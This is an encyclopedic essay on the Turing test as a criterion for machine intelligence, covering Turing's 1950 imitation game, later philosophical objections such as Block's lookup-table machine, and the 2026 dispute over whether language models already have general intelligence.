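# The Turing test as a criterion for machine intelligence, and how resemblance to humans misleads people about capability

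## What Turing proposed in 1950

The Turing test is a way of judging through conversation whether a machine is intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and then has to say which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test, which he called the "imitation game", in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*.

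The Turing test has since become the best-known standard for machine intelligence, and a much disputed one. Part of the dispute is over whether conversation, however good, can show that anything is thinking. Another part is practical, because a machine passes the test by resembling a person, while people who use a machine usually need it to get things right. Chatbots now write so much like people that this difference matters outside philosophy, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 2015 that people would hand authority to systems that only seem competent. Turing's own proposal differs in several ways from the test as it is usually described.

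### The question and its replacement

Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" and abandons it within a page. He reasons that answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think", and that the natural way to define them is to look at how people ordinarily use the words. But then an opinion survey "such as a Gallup poll" would settle the question, which he finds absurd. A poll would show what people are willing to call thinking but would reveal nothing about machines. Later in the article he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

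Instead of offering a better definition, Turing asks whether a digital computer could do well at a particular game, a question he regards as closely related to the original and much clearer. He means any imaginable computer, so it does not matter that the machines of 1950 would have done poorly. He also argues that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states, so it is enough to consider one such computer. The remaining question is whether somebody can write the right program.

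### The game

All three players in the first version of the game are human: one man, one woman, and an interrogator whose sex does not matter. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other players only as X and Y, and communicates with them by teleprinter so that their voices can't be heard. The interrogator questions both and must then decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the real woman, but the man can say the same.

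Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. The comparison is easy to overlook. Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to Turing's paper, argues that the first game is part of the scoring. Suppose that men posing as women fooled the interrogator in 40 games out of 100. A machine that fooled the interrogator in 40 out of 100 would then have done as well as the men. (Turing gives no such figures.)

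The typed format separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing sees little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he does not think a machine should be penalized for doing badly in beauty competitions. The two hidden parties, whom he calls witnesses, may boast of their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. The questions can cover almost any subject.

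### What the rules leave open

Read literally, the passage that introduces the machine has it pose as a woman, with a real woman as the other witness. A few pages later, Turing restates the question with a man as the other witness. Some commentators accept the literal reading. Copeland thinks Turing is unlikely to have meant it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees, based on the rest of the article and Turing's other writings from those years. On their reading, which is the standard one, the machine imitates a human being, and the other witness can be a man or a woman.

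The article is equally vague about who should judge, and sets no qualifications for the interrogator. *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion broadcast by the BBC in January 1952, took up the subject again. In it, Turing described a different arrangement, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden party that may be the machine or a person. He recognized that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. The 1950 game largely avoids this problem because the interrogator must give the two witnesses different labels.

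Turing also did not set a number of games or a length for the conversation. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that, without a required time limit, interrogators might continue until they felt sure. She lists three pass marks that later writers have used: doing as well as the man in the man-and-woman game, doing better than chance, and a figure of 70% taken from a forecast in Turing's 1950 article.

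### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was roughly 6,000 times the storage of the Manchester computer he worked on, which held about 165,000 binary digits. He also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

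The 70% figure is a modest guess about where engineering would stand around the year 2000, though many later writers have taken it for the pass mark. If interrogators are right in at most 70% of games, they mistake the machine for the human in at least 30%, which is the machine's win rate. If nobody could tell the two witnesses apart, interrogators would be guessing, and the win rate would be 50%. A machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would still lose seven games in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person.

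Turing distinguished his forecast from the criterion itself. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot quotes his estimate from a 1952 broadcast that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. His 1950 forecast had allowed about fifty years for a machine to reach a 30% win rate in five-minute games, so he evidently had different levels of difficulty in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same distinction more generally, treating the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, which the forecast sets to particular values. The criterion can therefore be a good one even if the forecast was wrong, and a machine that performs as forecast has not necessarily met it.

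### The wrong sum

Turing gives a few sample exchanges to show what the questioning might be like. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and says that it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Given a simple chess position, it takes 15 seconds and finds the mating move.

Turing's specimen answer to the addition problem is wrong. The correct total is 105721, but the specimen has a 6 in the hundreds place instead of a 7. The tens column adds up to 12, including the 1 carried from the units, so another 1 should be carried to the hundreds, where 9 + 7 + 1 makes 17. The specimen leaves out that carried 1, a common mistake among schoolchildren.

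Turing never comments on the error or says that he intended it. But he returns to arithmetic when he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for this game would not try to give the right answers, but would deliberately make mistakes "calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. An answer of 12, for example, would reveal the machine as much as an instant, correct answer would.

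So on long sums, a machine can do better in this game by being slow or wrong in the way people are than by calculating well. Someone who just wanted the sum would prefer to get 105721 immediately.

The test penalises a machine for ability above the human range as well as below it. It does not reward incompetence in general, since the chess answer is correct and a witness who could not follow a line of questioning would soon give itself away. Turing knew that the test was unfair to machines. He writes that a man who tried to pass for a computer would make "a very poor showing", and that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He calls this objection a very strong one, and answers only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine succeeds anyway.

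### Three objections and his replies

In about half of the article, Turing answers nine objections, including one based on theology and another on telepathy. Three of the nine still come up in most arguments about machine intelligence.

The objection from consciousness came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replies that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of other people. In practice, we follow what he calls a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and teachers use oral examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has only memorised it. Turing imagines a machine in such an examination defending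 a line of its sonnet. It answers that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day", and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He grants that consciousness is mysterious, but he does not think anyone has to solve the mystery before settling how well machines can play the game.

Other critics concede that machines can do a great deal but claim that no machine will ever do some particular thing, such as be kind, fall in love, make mistakes or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing suspects that they are generalising from the machines they have seen, most of which had one narrow purpose and very little storage. He distinguishes errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, which are false statements in the output. A machine in perfect working order can still print "0 = 1", and one that draws general conclusions from experience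 is bound to be wrong occasionally.

The third objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing answers that machines very often surprise him, usually because he has not properly worked out what they will do. People who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact sees at once everything that follows from it, which no one does. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, object that a programmer's surprise at his own oversight does not show that the machine has originated something. Turing also answers that a machine might learn, and that its teacher would then often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it.

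### Language models and prompts

Turing also saw learning as a way to save labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might program a machine for the imitation game by hand. He preferred to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He noted that learnt processes would not give completely certain results, so the machine might make some humanlike mistakes without being specially coached to do so.

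The systems that take the test today are products of learning in this broad sense, though their training is little like a child's schooling. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. It splits the passage into words and pieces of words and calculates how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that the pieces that came next in the training text receive higher probabilities. To produce an answer, the program selects a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it responds to requests instead of merely extending them.

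A language model's prompt is all the text it receives, which may include a question, the conversation so far, and instructions that the person in the conversation never sees. A persona prompt is a set of instructions to answer as a particular human character would, such as a bored student who types in lower case and dislikes arithmetic. The same model may answer an addition question with 105721 when asked plainly, but answer more slowly and vaguely under the persona prompt, although the model itself has not changed. When a language model takes the Turing test, the interrogator is therefore judging a combination of model and prompt, and somebody has often written the prompt with the interrogator in mind.

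### Three readings of the test

What follows if a machine passes depends on what kind of standard the test is. Turing's paper gives little support for reading it as a definition of intelligence, though several commentators have credited him with that view. On that reading, anything that fails lacks intelligence, even an otherwise intelligent machine that refused on principle to lie about being a machine. As Copeland notes, Turing speaks only of a "criterion", and he allows that a machine might think and still do badly because it is so unlike a man. In the 1952 broadcast he said that he did not want to give a definition of thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his remark that, if he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head.

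On a weaker reading, passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. Copeland compares passing to spontaneous breathing, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a person may be alive without it. This reading fits Turing's wording well, and Proudfoot shares it. It also makes the test easy to attack, because a single unintelligent machine that passed would refute it, and philosophers have imagined one that merely looks up stored replies. How much such a case proves depends on whether "sufficient" means sufficient in any conceivable world or only in the actual one. Shieber (2008) observes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that most philosophers regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition, yet it would seem mere stubbornness to deny that a machine was intelligent if it really passed a full version.

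The remaining possibility is that passing the test is evidence of intelligence. That evidence can be strong or weak, and later findings can overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours this reading, partly because Turing stated his forecast as a probability. Success in many long games against skilled interrogators would be much stronger evidence than success in one short game against a novice.

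In probability theory, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by the chance that an intelligent machine would pass, divided by the chance that an unintelligent one would. Suppose an intelligent machine would pass 80% of the time and an unintelligent one 10%. A pass then raises the odds eightfold, so someone who gave the machine a 20% chance of being intelligent (odds of one to four) would now give it about 67% (two to one). Now suppose developers find ways to get unintelligent machines through the test 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by only one and a third, raising the probability from 20% to 25%, even if the transcript is identical.

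## The case for judging intelligence by behaviour

Anyone who treats passing the Turing test as evidence of intelligence has to explain why behaviour is evidence of intelligence. The usual argument is that Turing's "polite convention" of assuming that other people think should extend to machines, because holding machines to a stricter standard would be unfair.

### The parity argument

Put more carefully, this is an argument from parity with three premises:

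1. People credit one another with intelligence on the strength of behaviour.
2. A machine that behaves in the same way offers the same evidence.
3. Anyone who accepts that evidence for people but not for machines needs a reason, and a difference in material (silicon instead of brain tissue) is not enough.

If all three are true, a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person deserves the same verdict.

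The premise that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour is only partly true. A tourist will ask a stranger for directions before the stranger has said a word, because the tourist already knows a great deal about people in general. A defender of the argument can answer that this knowledge came from watching people behave. Much of it surely did, but people also know their own minds and can see that others have similar bodies and upbringings.

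The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this sort of background knowledge against the premise about machines, in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In his view, we credit others with intelligence when we have good reason to believe that they are doing something like what we do, in a similar way. Part of that reason is knowing that the answers come from a human being without a phone to consult. He compares this to judging whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be for a shopper who knew that many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit.

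Maudlin's point leaves a gap in the argument. The same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another, depending on what else could have produced it. Language models can produce humanlike sentences in a way no human speaker can, by learning from enormous amounts of human writing. This difference has nothing to do with material, and Maudlin would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved. His reason therefore meets the demand in the third premise.

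Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any output, however good, would persuade him. He said no, because a big enough table of stored replies could produce the same output with no intelligence. That goes further than the fruit comparison. A shopper who suspects fakes can still cut the apple open, and knowing a system's origins makes its behaviour weaker evidence but not worthless. The imaginary table shows that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but behaviour can be evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it.

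### Evidence that can be overturned

The philosopher James Moor made this concession part of his defence of the test. In *An analysis of the turing test* (Moor, 1976), he treats passing as inductive evidence, which supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from his later work, in which a machine passes the test but is then found to have been operated by a human by remote control. The people who had called the machine intelligent would have to reassess, but their conclusion was not unreasonable given the evidence they had.

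Moor also accepts that evidence from outside a typed conversation could change the verdict on a machine's intelligence, and he welcomes further testing for that reason. But he thinks we can reach a verdict before collecting that evidence, a distinction that critics of the test tend to miss. Employers similarly hire people after an interview and a look at their references, knowing that they may later discover a mistake.

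In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), Moor rejects the reading of the test as a definition of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block also objects, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that this reading treats a measuring instrument as infallible. Moor's reading allows that the test can give wrong results.

Selmer Bringsjord objected in 1994 that an unintelligent machine might pass even a fairly long Turing test session by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that enough sessions with different expert interrogators make a lucky streak arbitrarily unlikely. These interrogators also know that one of the witnesses is a machine, so they are much harder to fool than someone who suspects nothing. But repetition helps less against a trick that works every time, unless the interrogators read earlier transcripts and change their approach.

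*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* raises a different objection, that Moor's reading explains almost nothing about what intelligence is, beyond being some property that success in the game indicates, whereas Turing was also interested in its nature. Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an alternative reading on which a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinking thing. She cites Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept". The objection may well be right about Turing, but it is a weaker objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. People measured temperature with thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat. But they could check a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water, while the only agreed cases for checking a test of humanlike intelligence are human beings.

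### Dennett's short probe

Moor's account does not explain why conversation should be such good evidence. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted 2004), Daniel Dennett argued that ordinary conversation draws on an enormous range of abilities. Following a joke or seeing why somebody has asked a question takes a great deal of knowledge about the world and about people, most of it too familiar for anyone to think of listing. Because the interrogator can move to any subject, a designer cannot prepare for a fixed set of questions. A few minutes of questioning can therefore reveal a lot about abilities that it never directly tests.

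A few questions on random topics will almost always expose a machine with large gaps in its abilities, but they will often miss small gaps. Suppose an interrogator picks ten topics at random. A machine that can handle 60% of all the topics the interrogator might raise has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of handling all ten, while a machine that can handle 95% has about a 60% chance.

*Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a post to an online discussion group on AI, quotes Dennett's complaint that philosophers had misused Turing's proposal. Dennett said that Turing had meant it as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", a challenge hard enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic, but philosophers had made it an excuse for endless argument about definitions and imaginary counterexamples. Dennett had softened by 2008, when he wrote in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* that Turing would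 not have regretted the unintended use, because the contests and the arguments about them had taught people something about machines.

The 1985 essay compares the Turing test to a traveller's test for great cities, which a city passes if it offers a symphony concert and a Rembrandt on a day chosen at random. A place that has both on an ordinary day will almost certainly have much else besides, though those two things alone do not make it great. The test is useful only because small towns do not normally hire an orchestra and borrow a painting just to pass, which they could do without becoming any greater.

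Chatbot developers often do prepare their programs specifically to pass a test. Dennett thought that an unrestricted test was "plenty strong if well used", but he also warned that weakened versions were everywhere. A program prepared for a weakened version is like a town that hires an orchestra to pass as a great city. His argument assumes that no way of getting through the questioning is easier than having the abilities being tested. That was a reasonable assumption in 1985, when nobody had come near to building a program that could keep up an open conversation. Training on a large share of everything people have written may be an easier way, or it may be a way of acquiring the abilities themselves, and the transcript of a short conversation will not show which it is.

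Dennett also rejects the common charge that the test is behaviourist, meaning that it reduces thinking to outward behaviour. In *Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's article, he calls the test "just scientific", because whatever thinking is, it should have effects people can observe, even if only indirectly. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement about whether the ball went through into an indisputable result.

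### Practical strengths

The Turing test also has practical advantages over a written examination. An interrogator who gets a vague answer can ask for an example, change one detail, or return to the subject later. Because the interrogator can invent questions during the conversation, developers cannot train a system on them in advance, as they can with the questions in a published examination. The interrogator is also actively trying to identify the machine, with help from the human witness.

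The Turing test does not require an agreed theory of intelligence, and there isn't one. Nor does it depend on the machine's design. Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that the machine could be a neural network or a computer made of DNA. She also points out that organisers can adjust the test's difficulty through the age or linguistic ability of the human witness, which answers the criticism that the test is all-or-nothing.

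These advantages depend on the interrogator, and one who spends five minutes on small talk gives up most of them. People also disagree about how hard interrogators may push. Proudfoot thinks that Turing's rules exclude the trick questions computer scientists like to use, such as asking who was defenceless in the sentence "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless." If she is right, a test that follows Turing's rules is less searching than Dennett's defence requires.

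Robert French objected in 1990 that the test detects only "culturally-oriented intelligence", since a good interrogator can ask about things that only someone who has lived as a human would know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that anything with that kind of intelligence has intelligence. French's objection therefore doesn't make a pass weaker evidence of intelligence, but it is another reason to conclude nothing from a failure.

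### The argument applied to language models

Chen, Belkin and colleagues applied the parity argument to large language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, conclude that current models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). They initially define AGI informally, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

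Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation. People infer that others understand from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They look for breadth, or ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those fields; a pocket calculator has depth but not breadth. Because no single test is decisive and any exact threshold would be arbitrary, they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California.

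| Tier | Evidence | Where models stood, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed for general intelligence, since few humans achieve this |

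The tiers are an improvement on relying on conversation alone. A system that can charm an interrogator but cannot solve a hard physics problem stops at the lowest tier, so a humanlike manner does not count as evidence of expertise. It is more doubtful that the expert-level evidence shows *general* ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recalls the computer scientist François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly denies that better benchmark scores show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence. However, that criticism presupposes an account of those requirements, and much of the appeal of judging by behaviour was that it did not need one.

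Chen and colleagues spend much of the article answering objections. In several replies, they take something that models lack and give a case in which people would ascribe intelligence without it.

- **Models state falsehoods confidently.** Humans have false memories and cognitive biases, and remain intelligent.
- **Models have no body.** People would ascribe intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his.
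- **Models have no goals of their own.** An oracle that answered accurately, but only when somebody asked, would still be intelligent.
- **Models have no picture of the physical world.** Having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- **Models need far more examples than a child does.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year.

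These replies work well against the claim that intelligence by definition requires a body or perfect accuracy, but less well against the view that the missing feature contributes to intelligence. Will Conner, in another comment at Daily Nous, says that people who insist on embodiment usually care about receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which Hawking did throughout his life. Conner also thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly, and the oracle example simply assumes that it need not. Daniel Story finds it inconsistent that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, but call it a human-centred bias when someone asks for human abilities that involve movement.

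The reply about falsehoods has a similar weakness. One commenter observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, and that one could check this against their actual mistakes, but found a language model's errors completely unpredictable. Human fallibility shows that intelligent minds can make mistakes, but not that all patterns of mistakes are equally compatible with understanding.

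### Moving goalposts

Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of predicting failure at a slightly harder task whenever a model succeeds at one that was supposed to be beyond it. This complaint is old. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once a machine has it, to preserve what is distinctive about humans.

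Sometimes, though, new evidence justifies changing a test of intelligence after a machine has passed it. Many people had expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play grandmaster chess. Deep Blue played at that level and could do almost nothing else, so they had been wrong. It made sense to give chess less weight after that, because passing a test is weaker evidence of intelligence when unintelligent machines are more likely to pass it.

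The accusation is fair against people who assume that a machine has no intelligence and conclude that whatever it has just done required none. Their reasoning is circular, and it lets no achievement count as evidence of intelligence. A sceptic can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their mind. Believers in machine intelligence should likewise say which failures would change theirs. Chen and colleagues also link the resistance to fear of social upheaval and of losing a special human status, but an argument motivated by fear may still be sound.

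Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that the goalposts have been moved the other way, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by weakening the term AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, they say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", and so holds that AI has it in one sense but not in another. This seems the most sensible view of the dispute over the word, and it leaves the more useful question of which abilities a given system has.

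### When the mechanism is known

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models alike. He argues that Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of the two as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. That principle is enough to explain what the models do, he says, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation, whereas human behaviour has no available explanation that could replace intelligence.

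Douglas Stalker raised a very similar objection against Moor in 1978, arguing that a computer's structure, program and surroundings would explain its success in the test without any mention of thought. Moor replied that explanations at different levels need not compete. One could describe the same event in terms of circuits, program instructions or reasoning, and the description in terms of reasoning might be the simplest and most useful.

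Moor's reply applies to Vannacci too. Brains have mechanisms, and neuroscientists may one day describe them completely. If a sufficient mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, such a description would show that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour, which no machine that works as its designers think it does could provide.

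The known principle also probably does not explain very much. Next-token prediction describes how developers train a model and what form its output takes. It does not explain why a particular model gives the correct answer to a hard sum rather than a plausible wrong one, because the model would produce either answer by predicting tokens. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

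The part of Vannacci's letter that still holds is close to Maudlin's point about fruit. Knowing how a model came to write as people do gives observers a reason to discount the resemblance. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of grief will describe grief convincingly whether or not it understands anything about it. Observers therefore have a reason to ask harder and less familiar questions, but knowing how the model was trained does not show them in advance what the answers will be.

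### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so matching outputs do not establish matching abilities. In a 1964 experiment, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few would credit them with flexible reasoning about people.

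Their more recent example is a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when told that the matter was uncertain.

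The argument also fails as a general principle, because different processes can produce the same ability. A person who adds on an imagined abacus and one who carries digits on paper can both add. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that behavioural similarity alone provides "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgement or reliable generalisation. It provides some insight, and how much depends on the variety of situations in which the behaviour was observed.

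Their evidence is more convincing than their principle. The difference between people and models in the news study matters because it appeared in their behaviour, once the researchers looked beyond the final ratings to how confidence changed with the evidence. In a 2025 medical study they cite, models stayed accurate when researchers removed key information from the input, but became unstable after minor changes to it. Accuracy without the necessary information suggests that the models were exploiting some regularity in the test questions. In both studies, researchers found a weakness by observing more behaviour, as Moor recommended, without needing to look inside the model.

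### How well the critics' evidence has lasted

Some of the critics' evidence from February 2026 is likely to date quickly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning", meaning tasks with many dependent steps. METR, which measures the length of task AI systems can complete, has found that this length is growing rapidly, so the claim needs a date and a specific model. However, METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is not dependable performance.

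The critics also played down the open mathematical problems that models had solved, including some from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. They called these cases isolated, a description that every further proof weakens. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they also say that the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques at speed, and they add that some problems on the list stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. More proofs would not answer these two objections, but a good deal of human mathematics also consists of recombining known techniques.

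Their economic evidence is weak for a different reason: profit and productivity are poor measures of intelligence, since a firm can employ very capable people and fail to profit from them. They cited a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns from AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The studies of news ratings and altered medical questions are more relevant to the dispute, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so researchers would have to repeat them to learn whether newer models have the same weaknesses.

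## Machines that could pass without understanding

A machine that merely looks up stored replies is the standard example of something that could pass the Turing test without thinking. Ned Block worked the example out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The philosopher John Searle had published a different example, the Chinese room, the year before. Both count against the claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. Block's machine does almost no processing of the words it receives, whereas Searle argues that even a machine that processes them as much as any program could would still not understand them.

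### Block's improved definition

Block begins by strengthening the view he wants to refute. If intelligence meant passing the Turing test, whether a machine was intelligent would depend on the interrogator, who might be gullible or might fail an intelligent machine because its style was machinelike. Block therefore drops the interrogator. He supposes that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms, although he doubts that anyone could.

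Block's final version, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He requires a capacity rather than a disposition because a clever prisoner who refuses to talk and someone who is completely paralysed are not disposed to reply, but both still have the capacity to reply sensibly, even if they will not or cannot use it.

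The usual counterexamples to behaviourism do not work against this definition. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour does not guarantee pain. It is much harder to see how anyone could pretend to be intelligent, perfectly and in every possible conversation, without being intelligent, but Block's machine is supposed to do this.

### The memorising machine

People can type only so many words in an hour, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite. Block imagines that a large and clever team, with a very large grant, lists every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team gives them a definite personality, such as that of his Aunt Bertha. The machine then works as follows:

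1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is over.

The machine has a sensible reply ready for anything the interrogator might type, even things no interrogator ever will, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board.

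Block argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its programmers', just as people's intelligence is their own however much their parents did to produce it. He says the memorising machine would be equally unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because all it does is match one string of words and copy out the next. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, though he admits he cannot say much about what that richness is.

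Later writers have tried to refine the example. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes that the table must be exhaustive, with no help from vaguely imagined tricks, and that it must not come from sentient beings acting out replies to every possible input. The second rule stops anyone from crediting the machine with its authors' thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's diagnosis altogether and argues that what matters is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its internal processes. A question about this morning's news might expose the machine, but Block answers that the team could imitate an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years.

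### The size of the table

Nobody could build a machine that stores every acceptable conversation in a table. If each word has ten acceptable choices, two words have 100 versions, three have 1,000, and a conversation of 100 words, about half a minute of speech, has 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could hold a whole conversation, the table would need the atoms of 10²⁰ universes.

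Block describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator contributes half of the 100 words, the tree has 10⁵⁰ branches, about the number of atoms in the Earth. Doubling the conversation to 200 words brings the total back to 10¹⁰⁰. Block's own rough estimate for an hour-long test is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, based on a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each.

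He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, people could reject it without having a better one.

Block also suggests that something similar might be physically possible after all. The full machine converses perfectly, whereas people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by with a fairly small number of stored trees and "a bag of tricks". This hybrid is much less tidy than the original example but much more like something an engineer might build.

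### Shieber's reply

Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is "right in principle". In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, he works out how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation if it had to fit inside the universe. Every additional word multiplies the size of the machine's table, so even a vast amount of extra storage extends the conversation very little.

Shieber estimates that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. He divides a generous estimate of its volume by the smallest volume in which physics might allow a bit to be stored, then rounds up. He also estimates that English carries about five bits of information per word, as if each word were chosen from 32 equally likely options. The longest conversation the table can cover is then the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰, or about 670 bits, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could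 store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as he estimated, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

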